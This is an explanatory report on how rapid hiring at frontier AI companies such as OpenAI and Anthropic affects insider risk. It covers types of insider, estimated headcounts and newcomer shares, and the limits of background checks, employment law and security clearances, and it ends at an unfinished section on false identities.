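# Rapid hiring at frontier AI companies and the vetting of their staff

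## What insider risk and personnel vetting mean at an AI company

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them have grown from hundreds of employees to thousands within a few years, and in that time their models and research have become targets for spies and competitors. Someone who wants to steal them can attack the company's computers from outside or go through a person who already has a badge and a password. A company that hires fast gives this access to many people it has only just met.

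An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's premises, systems or information. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, includes employees, contractors, vendors and repair staff, as well as people who once had access but have since left. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm, whether deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness.

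Some specialists use "insider" more narrowly. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Paul Martin formerly headed the British authority on personnel security, now called the NPSA. For years it defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, though it has since changed its definitions. Neither definition covers an honest engineer, and the old British one also excludes an engineer who loses a laptop. The wide sense suits a question about hiring better, because nobody knows on the day of hiring who will later cause harm.

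Personnel vetting covers all checks, before and after hiring, on whether a person can be trusted with access. One part of it is the background check, a commercial service that checks a candidate's identity, work history, education and criminal record before hiring. A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information, and companies cannot issue one.

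Personnel vetting is meant to establish trustworthiness, which Martin and Mercer break down into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. A background check gives some evidence of integrity and competence, since it can expose a false degree or a fraud conviction, but it gives very little evidence of a stranger's intentions.

### What an insider can take

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make a model work. Anyone who copies them can run the model without doing further research. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the crown jewels of an AI company because they embody its whole investment in data, algorithms and computing power, and because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. But the weights of a large model make a very big file, which the company can keep on a few guarded servers and which is hard to copy out unnoticed.

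A thief can apply a stolen training method to every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same organisation, examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that obtained this technique before publication could have improved each of its own models, but would have needed chips, data and engineers to do so. A thief without these can sell the method to someone who has them.

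Methods are hard to keep secret because some can be explained in a few sentences, though others take tens of thousands of lines of code. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Source code gives a competitor the working version of a method, including details that a spoken description leaves out. Engineers may also have left passwords and keys to other systems in the code by mistake. Unreleased results are useful even without the code, because a competitor who learns which experiments worked and which failed can skip the failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the advantage lasts weeks for some innovations and years for others.

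Governments also pay insiders for customer data. In 2022 a court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had sold private information about users connected with critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. A company whose chatbot people consult about their health, work or politics holds records that a government could use in the same way.

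Staff also discuss methods in meetings, draw them on whiteboards and leave them on screens, which makes conference rooms worth spying on. US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI employee hid a recording device in one. Reading a screen takes no technical skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than fifteen minutes.

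The study consulted twenty specialists around a workshop in May 2025. They ranked human intelligence, meaning the use of people to obtain secrets, as the most pressing category of threat to training methods, based on their judgement rather than a count of thefts.

### Five kinds of insider

A background check covers a person's past, so it can catch only trouble that began before the person applied.

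Some insiders join a company in order to steal from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a costly but highly effective method called candidate placement, in which an intelligence service trains its own agent and helps that agent become a strong applicant for a sensitive post. Background checks are most likely to catch insiders who join with this intent, especially a false-identity applicant, who seeks the job under an invented or borrowed identity. But an agent with a real name, a real doctorate and no criminal record will pass. Martin and Mercer report that, among known insiders, such infiltration is less common than turning after joining. They also warn that the most capable insiders may never be discovered, so known cases probably understate the number of well-prepared infiltrators.

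An employee who joined honestly may later start working for an outsider. The best figures on this come from government service. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, counted 67 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1990. Sixty percent had volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy, and 40 percent had been recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 percent of this second group and family or friends recruited the rest, so a foreign service made the first move in about a quarter of all cases. Money was a motive for 28 percent of the 67 and divided loyalties for 22 percent.

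Outside recruiters play an even smaller part in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), where outsiders had recruited or induced 157 insiders, or 14.0 percent of the collection. Neither set of cases comes from AI companies, whose staff may well receive more approaches than the average employee. But both suggest that a company that watches only for foreign recruiters will miss people who seek out a buyer themselves. Checks before hiring cannot detect a decision that the person has not yet made, and can at most find things that make it more likely, such as heavy debts or ties to a hostile organisation.

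An adversary can coerce an employee by talking them into a minor breach of the rules, telling them it was serious and perhaps criminal, and threatening to report it unless they keep cooperating. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this tactic alongside plainer threats, including threats against relatives. A background check might turn up debts or an old offence that an extortionist could use, but it is unlikely to show that the applicant's parents live within reach of a hostile government, which would be no fault of the applicant.

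Employees who take files to a new job usually do so without direction from a spy agency. InformationWeek's *The Mind of the Inside Attacker* gives second-hand figures that three-quarters of known thieves of intellectual property had authorised access to what they took, and some 65 percent had a new job lined up. xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, alleging this kind of theft. The company that loses the files ran its check at hiring, years too early to detect the theft. The new employer runs its check at the right time, but only confirms that the applicant worked at the old company, without finding out what the applicant copied there.

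Carelessness is the insider risk least likely to show up in someone's past. CISA distinguishes negligence, such as knowingly breaking a rule by holding a secure door open for a stranger, from accidents, such as mistyping an address and emailing a sensitive document to a competitor. *Reducing Insider Risk*, guidance that NPSA published under its former name, CPNI, adds two causes that are directly relevant to a company moving quickly: ignorance of the rules and pressure of work. Employees with spotless records are also as vulnerable as anyone to a skilled questioner, who can draw out secrets without their realizing that the conversation matters. In training, OpenAI has told its staff a story about a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee and asks about work.

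### From the first check to the last day

A company can reduce these risks at five stages: the check before hiring, onboarding, access, monitoring and departure. Martin and Mercer sort protective measures into those that come before the organisation decides to trust a person, those that come after, and foundations such as governance and culture that support both. Of the five stages, only the check before hiring comes before that decision. EP Wired's *Building a Comprehensive Insider Threat Defense Program* (2026) argues that criminal-history checks and references are still necessary but no longer enough on their own, which follows almost directly from the five kinds of insider.

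During onboarding, the company issues accounts and equipment and teaches the rules. This is its main opportunity to prevent carelessness caused by ignorance of those rules. New employees will probably keep whatever access the company grants them in the first week.

Access determines how much damage an insider can do. Under need-to-know access, staff can reach only the information their own work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat dividing information into compartments as the central principle for protecting training methods, since it reduces the number of people who know the whole. But strict compartments slow collaboration, and engineers often need to know a method in order to apply it. Access also tends to grow as people change roles and keep their old permissions, which security staff call privilege creep. Even a perfect system of permissions would not stop employees from remembering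 what they have learned.

At the monitoring stage, a company might notice that an employee has changed. Software can flag unusual behaviour on the network or block the transfer of sensitive files, and colleagues can raise concerns through a confidential channel, though many will not. MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, which compared employees who reported test messages with those who did not, put the reporting rate for insider-threat incidents at no more than 39 percent.

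When an employee leaves, the company removes their access and recovers its devices and data, a process called offboarding. This is its last chance to stop the employee from taking files to a competitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA has recently expanded its guidance on offboarding, adding material on departures that end badly. Offboarding cannot recover what the employee knows, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that people who leave may not realise which parts of their knowledge are proprietary.

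### Why growth differs from size

A company's size is distinct from its growth rate. Size matters because the risk of a leak rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with a method. If each of *n* people has the same small, independent chance *p* of causing a serious leak in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Growth changes the newcomer share, the fraction of current staff who joined within the last year. Suppose a company grows by a fraction *g* in a year, loses a fraction *a* of the staff it began with, and keeps all its new hires through the end of the year. The newcomer share is then (*g* + *a*) / (1 + *g*), whatever the company's size.

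The table compares two invented companies that each lose 10 percent of their original staff. For the last row, *p* is an arbitrary 1 in 10,000, and everyone on staff at the end of the year has access.

| | Large, stable company | Small company that doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at start of year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hires during the year | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Staff at end of year | 10,000 | 2,000 |
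| Newcomer share | 10% | 55% |
| Longer-serving colleagues per newcomer | 9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of at least one serious leak in a year | 63% | 18% |

The two companies run almost the same number of background checks, but in the stable company each newcomer has nine colleagues who know the rules, and managers have watched most of the staff for more than a year. The company that doubled has fewer people who can explain how things work, and for more than half its employees it has less than a year of ordinary behaviour to judge any change against.

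Yet based on size alone, the stable company is at greater risk of a leak. The smaller company would face the same risk only if its average employee were five times as likely to cause one.

Only evidence can show whether fast growth raises that likelihood, and by how much. Hurried checks and a poor grasp of the rules would raise it. But most known insiders turned against their employer after joining, and long-serving employees have had years to gain permissions and knowledge. A high share of newcomers is a worry because the company has had less time to find out whether they are honest, not because it is a reason to think them less so. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of the security start-up Above Security, asked in the Journal's report whether AI companies' ability to manage insider risk "is scaling at the same pace" as their workforces. His company sells tools for detecting insider risk, and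 he gave no figures.

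## How fast the companies have grown and how new their staff are

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes both numbers from the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the AI newsletter thezvi cites page 228 for the second. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has a notice on its cover that the contents are incomplete and may change. But investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its staff numbers are probably more reliable than a journalist's unnamed source or a data company's estimate.

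Most figures for OpenAI's staff come from the press. One exception is the filed accounts of its British subsidiary, which show an average of 110 employees there in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

### Headcounts from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had more than doubled its staff since February and that Anthropic had more than tripled its staff since the start of the year. The site's directory of OpenAI's leaders, *OpenAI*, put the company's staff at roughly 4,000 in January 2026 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2026) and roughly 4,500 in July (Palazzolo, 2026). Fortune (2025) gives staff figures for Anthropic for late 2023 and December 2025.

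In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan, according to Tetley (2026), *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report and got no immediate answer from OpenAI, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* notes.

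Workforce-data companies estimate headcounts, largely from public professional profiles. Revelio Labs publishes quarterly estimates for Anthropic. TrueUp, a technology jobs site, shows a count for OpenAI supplied by Workforce.ai.

| Company | Date | Employees | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Press report | The Information |
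| OpenAI | January 2026 | about 4,000 | Press report | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Press report | Tetley |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | about 4,500 | Press report | Palazzolo |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | 7,000 | Workforce-data estimate | TrueUp |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | about 8,000 | Press report of a plan | Tetley |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report | The Information |
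| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Press report | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | about 500 | Press report | Fortune |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 729 | Workforce-data estimate | Revelio Labs |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | Company figure | IBTimes UK |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | 1,341 | Workforce-data estimate | Revelio Labs |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | about 1,960 | Calculated from the company's growth rate | IBTimes UK |
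| Anthropic | December 2025 | about 2,300 | Press report | Fortune |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | 3,134 | Workforce-data estimate | Revelio Labs |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | 4,747 | Workforce-data estimate | Revelio Labs |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | Company figure | IBTimes UK |

The lowest of the three figures for Anthropic in late 2023 is the most likely. In November 2024, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, according to Contrary Research. His figure of 950 is close to the 940 in the prospectus.

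Revelio's estimate of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2024 is 43 percent above the company's own number. One reason may be that the two counts include different people. Revelio places 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa, more than in Western Europe, and puts their median salary at $14,000. Some of them may be contractors, or people who only name Anthropic in an online profile. Contractors are insiders too, so a company's employee count understates its number of insiders, though these figures do not show by how much.

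The two OpenAI figures for July 2026, 4,500 and 7,000, differ by 2,500 people. If OpenAI had kept to its reported plan since March, it would have had about 5,900 employees by the middle of July. Either hiring had stalled at 4,500, or Palazzolo updated the list of leaders without updating the headcount, or the Workforce.ai figure of 7,000 is too high. The last two may both be true. If Workforce.ai overcounted OpenAI by as much as Revelio overcounted Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, the real number would be between 4,900 and 5,600. This is a guess, because nothing shows that the two suppliers make the same mistakes.

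Other estimates for OpenAI are too unreliable to use. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) gives a total of 2,659 employees in April but also lists 5,012 in New York. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives 464 for December 2025, probably because it counts only staff listed under the name of one legal entity within the company.

Despite these doubts about the figures, both companies have clearly grown fast. OpenAI went from 770 people to about 4,000 in a little over two years, roughly doubling each year. Anthropic has grown faster. It had well under half of OpenAI's staff in 2023, and by late 2026 it had either nearly caught up or moved ahead, depending on which OpenAI figure is right.

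Amodei said in the same remarks that Anthropic had reduced its hiring to maintain quality, because "talent density beats talent mass". The slowdown did not last long. Anthropic added roughly 650 people in 2024, about 1,360 between the end of that year and early December 2025, and then 3,000 in the following ten months. Revelio's count of new job postings, which may be a weaker indicator, rose from 197 a month in 2025 to 422 a month in 2026.

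Fast growth was also common among smaller AI companies in 2023. The Information reported that Cohere, which develops language models, had grown from 150 to 275 people that year, and Synthesia, which makes video software, from 139 to 300. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI are harder to compare because each is part of a larger company, and its headcount depends on which employees are counted as lab staff.

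### How many of the staff are new

The newcomer share depends on a company's growth *g* and on the fraction *a* of its original staff who leave. Of *N* original employees, (1 − *a*)*N* remain at the end of the period, when the company employs (1 + *g*)*N* people. Everyone else is new:

*s* = 1 − (1 − *a*) / (1 + *g*)

This is the formula from the previous section in another form. It counts only the people on staff at the end of the period, so it stays correct even if some recruits join and leave before then. Those recruits still add to the work of vetting, because the company has to hire at least (*g* + *a*)*N* people, and more if some leave before the period ends.

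Under OpenAI's reported plan, *g* is 3,500 divided by 4,500, or 78 percent. If nobody left, 44 percent of the 8,000 employees at the end of the year would have joined since March. If 10 percent of the original 4,500 left and OpenAI still reached 8,000, that share would be 49 percent. The true departure rate is unlikely to be zero. Palazzolo mentions that senior technical and research leaders have left OpenAI in recent years, but a few prominent departures do not establish a rate for the whole company.

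March to December is also less than a full year. If a company grew from the roughly 4,000 employees of January 2026 to 8,000, half its staff would be new with no departures, and 55 percent would be new if 10 percent of the original employees left.

| Company and period | Start | End | Growth | New staff, no departures | New staff, 10% departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February to late 2023 | 375 | 770 | 105% | 51% | 56% |
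| Anthropic, start to late 2023 | 85 | 300 | 253% | 72% | 75% |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | 1,960 | 5,300 | 170% | 63% | 67% |
| OpenAI's plan, March to December 2026 | 4,500 | 8,000 | 78% | 44% | 49% |

Anthropic's recent numbers are more striking than OpenAI's, and they describe growth that has already happened. About two-thirds of its staff in September 2026 had joined within the year. Since Fortune counted about 2,300 employees in early December 2025, more than half of the September staff must have been there for less than ten months. With 10 percent departures, Anthropic had 0.5 longer-serving colleagues for each newcomer, compared with 0.8 at the invented company of the previous section, which doubled in a year with the same rate of departures.

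OpenAI may well miss its target. If it ended the year with 6,000 employees, 25 percent of them would have joined since March if nobody had left, or about 33 percent if 10 percent of the March staff had left. OpenAI has advertised more than 800 openings, according to Business Today's *OpenAI has over 800 job openings*, but some may go unfilled, and one advertisement can lead to several hires.

The table also shows that a high share of newcomers is not new at these companies. Anthropic's share was higher in 2023 than in 2026, but in 2023 it had only about 215 recruits, few enough for the founders to have met them all. In the year to September 2026 it had more than 3,300, and a process that depends on senior people knowing each recruit could hardly work for that many.

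Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* repeats the Financial Times's estimate that the plan would require OpenAI to hire about 12 people a day. That matches 3,500 additional employees spread over the 285 days left in the year, but it includes weekends and leaves out replacements for staff who leave. Counting only working days, OpenAI would have to hire 17 or 18 people a day, or about 20 if it also had to replace a tenth of its original staff. It would have to vet more people than that if some candidates failed the checks or withdrew, and Anthropic has warned that applicants may include people with false identities.

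Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that competition, the departure of senior staff or its own very rapid growth could make it drift from its mission, and that this could undermine the culture it considers decisive for its success, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. The warning is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. All seven founders are still at Anthropic, so it has kept some of the people best placed to explain its rules, though they are now a much smaller part of the company.

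### What the new staff do

The newcomer share counts new accountants and new researchers equally, although they can do very different amounts of damage. According to the Financial Times, most of OpenAI's planned hires would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. The company also wanted specialists in what it called "technical ambassadorship" to help business customers use its tools better. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of the hiring to Frontier, an OpenAI platform for running AI agents inside a customer's own systems. Frontier requires hands-on development at the customer's site.

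AI companies call some of the people who do this work forward-deployed engineers. They work inside a customer's business and adapt the models to its needs, an approach that Vedomosti's *OpenAI планирует почти удвоить штат сотрудников до конца года* (2026) traces to the data company Palantir. These engineers have little need for model weights, since customers use the models through OpenAI's service. But they may see customers' confidential data, and they spend much of the working day away from OpenAI's offices and managers.

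OpenAI's recent senior hires also show the turn towards sales. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists the head of marketing at the software company ServiceNow and the leader of Google Cloud's partner programmes, along with a prominent AI researcher from Meta. *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI hired xAI's head of sales to sell its cybersecurity products, after recruiting two people in Europe from the coding company Cursor. OpenAI had also hired staff from the team that runs computing for SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI. People who build and run computing clusters may need much deeper access than salespeople do.

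Revelio Labs estimates that in June 2026 Anthropic had 1,383 employees in engineering, 1,637 in finance and operations, and 1,724 in sales and marketing, which puts about 70 percent of the staff outside engineering. Only some of the engineers would need access to the model weights, mainly those who train the models or run them for customers. An engineer who builds a billing page does not need it, and neither does a recruiter. The split is rough because it has no category for researchers, so Revelio must have counted them under one of the three headings, and the total may include people Anthropic does not employ. The figures also cover all staff, not just new hires.

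Thousands of people have joined, but most of them probably don't need access to the model weights, and a company that enforced need-to-know access could concentrate its deepest checks on a much smaller group. The other staff would still matter, because a salesperson may know which customers use a model and for what, and any employee may overhear a training method in a meeting. The access people need for their work may also differ from the access the company's systems give them.

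A company-wide average can also hide large differences between teams. If sales grew from 50 people to 500 while a research team of 50 added five, the sales team would be at least 90 percent new and the research team might be only 9 percent new. Even so, an insider might be able to do more harm on the research team.

Some staff arrive through acquisitions, which bring in a whole team at once. Tetley reports that in March 2026 alone OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose tools test the security of AI agents, and announced plans to buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers. It had bought several other start-ups the year before. The buyer selects a whole company, and most of the people who work there never applied to join the buyer. If the buyer wants to vet them like other recruits, it has to do so during or after the purchase, when refusing one engineer may endanger the deal.

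### Why the companies keep hiring

Anthropic has hired at this pace while its AI model, Claude, has taken over most of its programming. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from an amended version of the prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. From July through September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Since April, the monthly value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding share awards. Anthropic calculated that value using its customer prices, which are probably higher than its computing costs.

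Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) points out that many other American companies were laying people off or pausing hiring when OpenAI's plan became public, often giving AI as the reason. The AI companies differ because demand for their products has grown much faster than their workforces. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, while its headcount had grown five- to sixfold. With as many employees per dollar of revenue as at the end of 2024, it would have needed about 81,000 people. AI may have saved the company a great deal of labour, but the company still needed thousands more employees.

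It is unclear how much of this saving is due to AI. A software company can usually serve more customers without hiring in proportion, and Anthropic credits Claude with only part of the effect. The number of lines of code written is also a poor measure of useful work.

Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing the work of AI agents. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, but that people "still set research priorities and judge results", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. If good ideas are plentiful and agents are cheap, each additional person who can choose between ideas and judge results becomes more valuable. This would give a company a reason to hire more researchers, at least until its models can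 do that work too.

Competition for business customers explains much of the hiring in sales. Large customers expect someone to negotiate the contract, connect the model to their systems and provide support when it fails. Figures from Ramp, a payments company, suggested that businesses buying AI for the first time chose Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI, the reverse of a year earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson rejected the comparison, saying that large companies do not pay for contracts worth millions with a credit card, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI vrea 8.000 de angajați până la finalul lui 2026*. The objection is reasonable, but OpenAI was still counting on business customers for about half of its revenue by the end of 2026, up from about 40 percent. Arroyo adds that it was looking for new sources of income ahead of a possible stock-market listing.

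AI may therefore slow the growth in headcount without slowing the growth in how much each employee can affect. An engineer responsible for 45 times as much code can hardly read it as closely as before. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code, which should catch some errors, but a person is now less likely to notice a harmful change that Claude misses.

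## Background checks before hiring

Under OpenAI's reported plan, 17 or 18 recruits would join every working day, and each would normally need a background check first. American employers usually buy these checks from screening companies, which compare an applicant's claims with the records of courts, universities and former employers. A check can catch a lie about the past if a record exists and the screening company knows where to look.

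### What each step finds and misses

The applicant first gives written consent and fills in a form with their date of birth, Social Security number, former names and past addresses. The later searches depend on this form, so if an applicant leaves out a year spent in another state, that state's courts may not be searched unless the address turns up elsewhere.

To check identity, the screening company looks up the names and addresses that commercial databases link to the applicant's Social Security number. This usually exposes a number that is invented or belonged to someone who has died. The search confirms that a person with this name and number exists, but not that the applicant is that person, so someone with a complete stolen identity can pass. Federal law separately requires employers to examine every new employee's identity and work-authorisation documents, which some employers have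 been able to do over video since 2023.

To check work history, the screening company asks former employers or a payroll database to confirm job titles and dates. This exposes invented jobs and stretched dates. Many employers confirm nothing more because they fear lawsuits, so someone who resigned during an investigation can look the same as someone who left on good terms. Start-ups that have closed may have nobody left to answer. The screening company also usually verifies only the jobs on the résumé, so it is unlikely to find a side business that the applicant hasn't disclosed.

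Universities or a central clearing house confirm degrees, so a false American doctorate is easy to catch, though a false foreign one takes longer. A genuine degree may come with an obligation that the registrar has no reason to mention, such as a scholarship that requires the graduate to return home and work for the government that paid for it.

Private employers have no access to a complete national file of criminal records. Screening companies search the courts in places where the applicant has lived, the federal courts and commercial databases, which have gaps. Foreign records are much harder to get because each country has its own rules, some countries release a record only to the person concerned, and a name may have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. A researcher who moved to the United States three years ago can have a clean American record that covers only those three years.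 Criminal record checks also miss misconduct that was never reported, such as that of an engineer whose last employer caught them copying files and dismissed them without reporting it.

References can provide evidence of how someone works and treats colleagues, but the applicant chooses them. An employer learns more by also calling people the applicant did not name, but this takes time and may alert the applicant's current employer.

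A check of U.S. records often takes two to five business days, and checking foreign records can add weeks. Software does most of the searching, so the employer's staff may spend only an hour or two on each recruit.

None of these steps checks for undisclosed outside ties. A company can ask applicants about other jobs, shareholdings and foreign funding, and a false answer gives it grounds for dismissal later, but only if it discovers the falsehood. Checks before hiring also cannot detect recruitment that happens afterwards. Linwei Ding had been an engineer at Google for about three years when, according to prosecutors, a Chinese start-up offered him a job.

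Figures from the defence industry suggest that foreign recruiters pay at least as much attention to current staff as to job applications. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* summarises about 2,900 incidents from the 2025 fiscal year in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology from companies with clearances. They used academic résumés to make contact in 15 percent of incidents and targeted experts already working in the industry in 28 percent. Those experts had replaced résumé submissions as the main focus since the previous year's report. The figures cover only incidents that companies noticed and reported, so they would omit any applicant who was hired without raising suspicion.

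### What the law lets an employer ask

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to any report an employer buys from a screening company, even if it contains nothing about credit. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, tells employers to notify the applicant in writing, separately from the application form, and to get written permission. The law requires the notice to be in a document "that consists solely of the disclosure". Courts take this literally, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against an employer that had put a liability waiver on the same page.

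The law permits much deeper checks than most employers buy. A company can commission an investigative consumer report, which involves interviews with people who know the applicant, such as former colleagues and neighbours. Product Law Perspective's *Before Obtaining a Consumer Report* explains that this requires extra disclosures to the applicant and, if the applicant asks, a written account of the nature and scope of the investigation within five days.

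An employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a background report must first send them a copy and a summary of their rights, then a second notice once it has decided, according to MTAS's *Fair Credit Act*. Product Law Perspective advises waiting at least five business days between the two notices, which gives the applicant time to point out errors, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name. The FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?* lists a requirement that screening companies use "strict procedures" to ensure that public records in employment reports are complete and up to date.

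California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, adds its own rules. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life, even when they involve no interviews. The employer must identify the screening company and offer the applicant a copy of the report. The screening company generally may not report convictions more than seven years old, whereas federal law sets no time limit for convictions. It also generally may not report arrests that did not lead to a conviction, unless the case is still open.

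Under California's Fair Chance Act, in force since 2018, an employer with at least five staff may not ask about convictions until it has made a conditional offer. If it then finds a conviction, it must weigh the seriousness of the offence, the time that has passed and the nature of the job, and give the applicant at least five business days to respond before a final refusal. A company could still refuse to hire someone with a recent conviction for computer fraud to look after its model weights, but it could not reject everyone with a record.

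California also restricts employers' use of credit reports, with an exception for jobs that involve access to trade secrets. The exception probably covers many research and engineering jobs at frontier AI companies, which could then check candidates' credit reports for the heavy debts that make a person easier to bribe.

Some security officers recommend looking into applicants' social ties and finances, and even using lie detectors, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网. US federal law forbids most private employers from asking applicants to take a lie-detector test, and discrimination law limits how employers may use nationality.

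The California rules delay the criminal-record check until the end of hiring, when a team has already chosen its candidate and wants them to start. But the rules add only days to the process, so they would explain little of a company's decision to check its staff lightly.

### How a security clearance differs

An applicant for a security clearance has to disclose much of what a commercial check leaves out, including foreign contacts and travel, relatives, debts and drug use. Lying on the questionnaire is a federal crime. The FBI compares the applicant's fingerprints with its files. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them, including some the applicant did not suggest. Then, in a stage called adjudication, an official judges the results against published guidelines on matters including foreign influence and outside activities.

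This process has a far better chance of finding a hidden tie or a conviction abroad, but it is no better at predicting what someone will do later. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both sold secrets to Moscow while they held clearances. The government now supplements the first investigation with continuous vetting, which runs automated record checks for as long as a person holds a position of trust. At the end of June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

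More thorough checks take longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports the average times for applicants from industry that DCSA gave to an advisory committee in 2026.

| Stage | Secret, days | Top Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

More than half of each total comes after the investigators finish. Government-wide figures for the investigation stage alone are somewhat lower. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, gives averages for April to June 2026 of 82 days for high-risk positions, which include those requiring Top Secret clearance, and 57 days for moderate-risk positions, which include those requiring Secret clearance.

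Older figures look better because they exclude the slowest tenth of cases. Even without those cases, the whole process for high-risk positions took 148 days in the first quarter of 2026, about twice the 75-day target.

The government's statistics are also inconsistent. For the fastest 90 percent of investigations in April to June, the Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 67 and 49 days, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives 60 and 40. *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide from the jobs site ClearedJobs, notes that GAO, the congressional audit office, found 36 of the 42 timing statistics it sampled to be inaccurate. GAO attributed some of the errors to a miscalculation at DCSA. The figures are reliable enough to show that a clearance takes months, compared with days for a commercial check, but not to rank one quarter against the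 next.

A frontier AI company cannot put its recruits through this process on its own initiative. Only a company with a facility clearance may handle classified information, and National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a company cannot nominate itself for one. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for a specific contract. Access to unreleased model weights does not meet this requirement because the weights, however valuable, are ordinary company property and not classified.

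A company can hire people who already have security clearances. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior security investigator requires one, according to 虎嗅网. This might work for a small security team, but requiring clearances for all staff would exclude most of the world's AI researchers.

### Applicants under false identities

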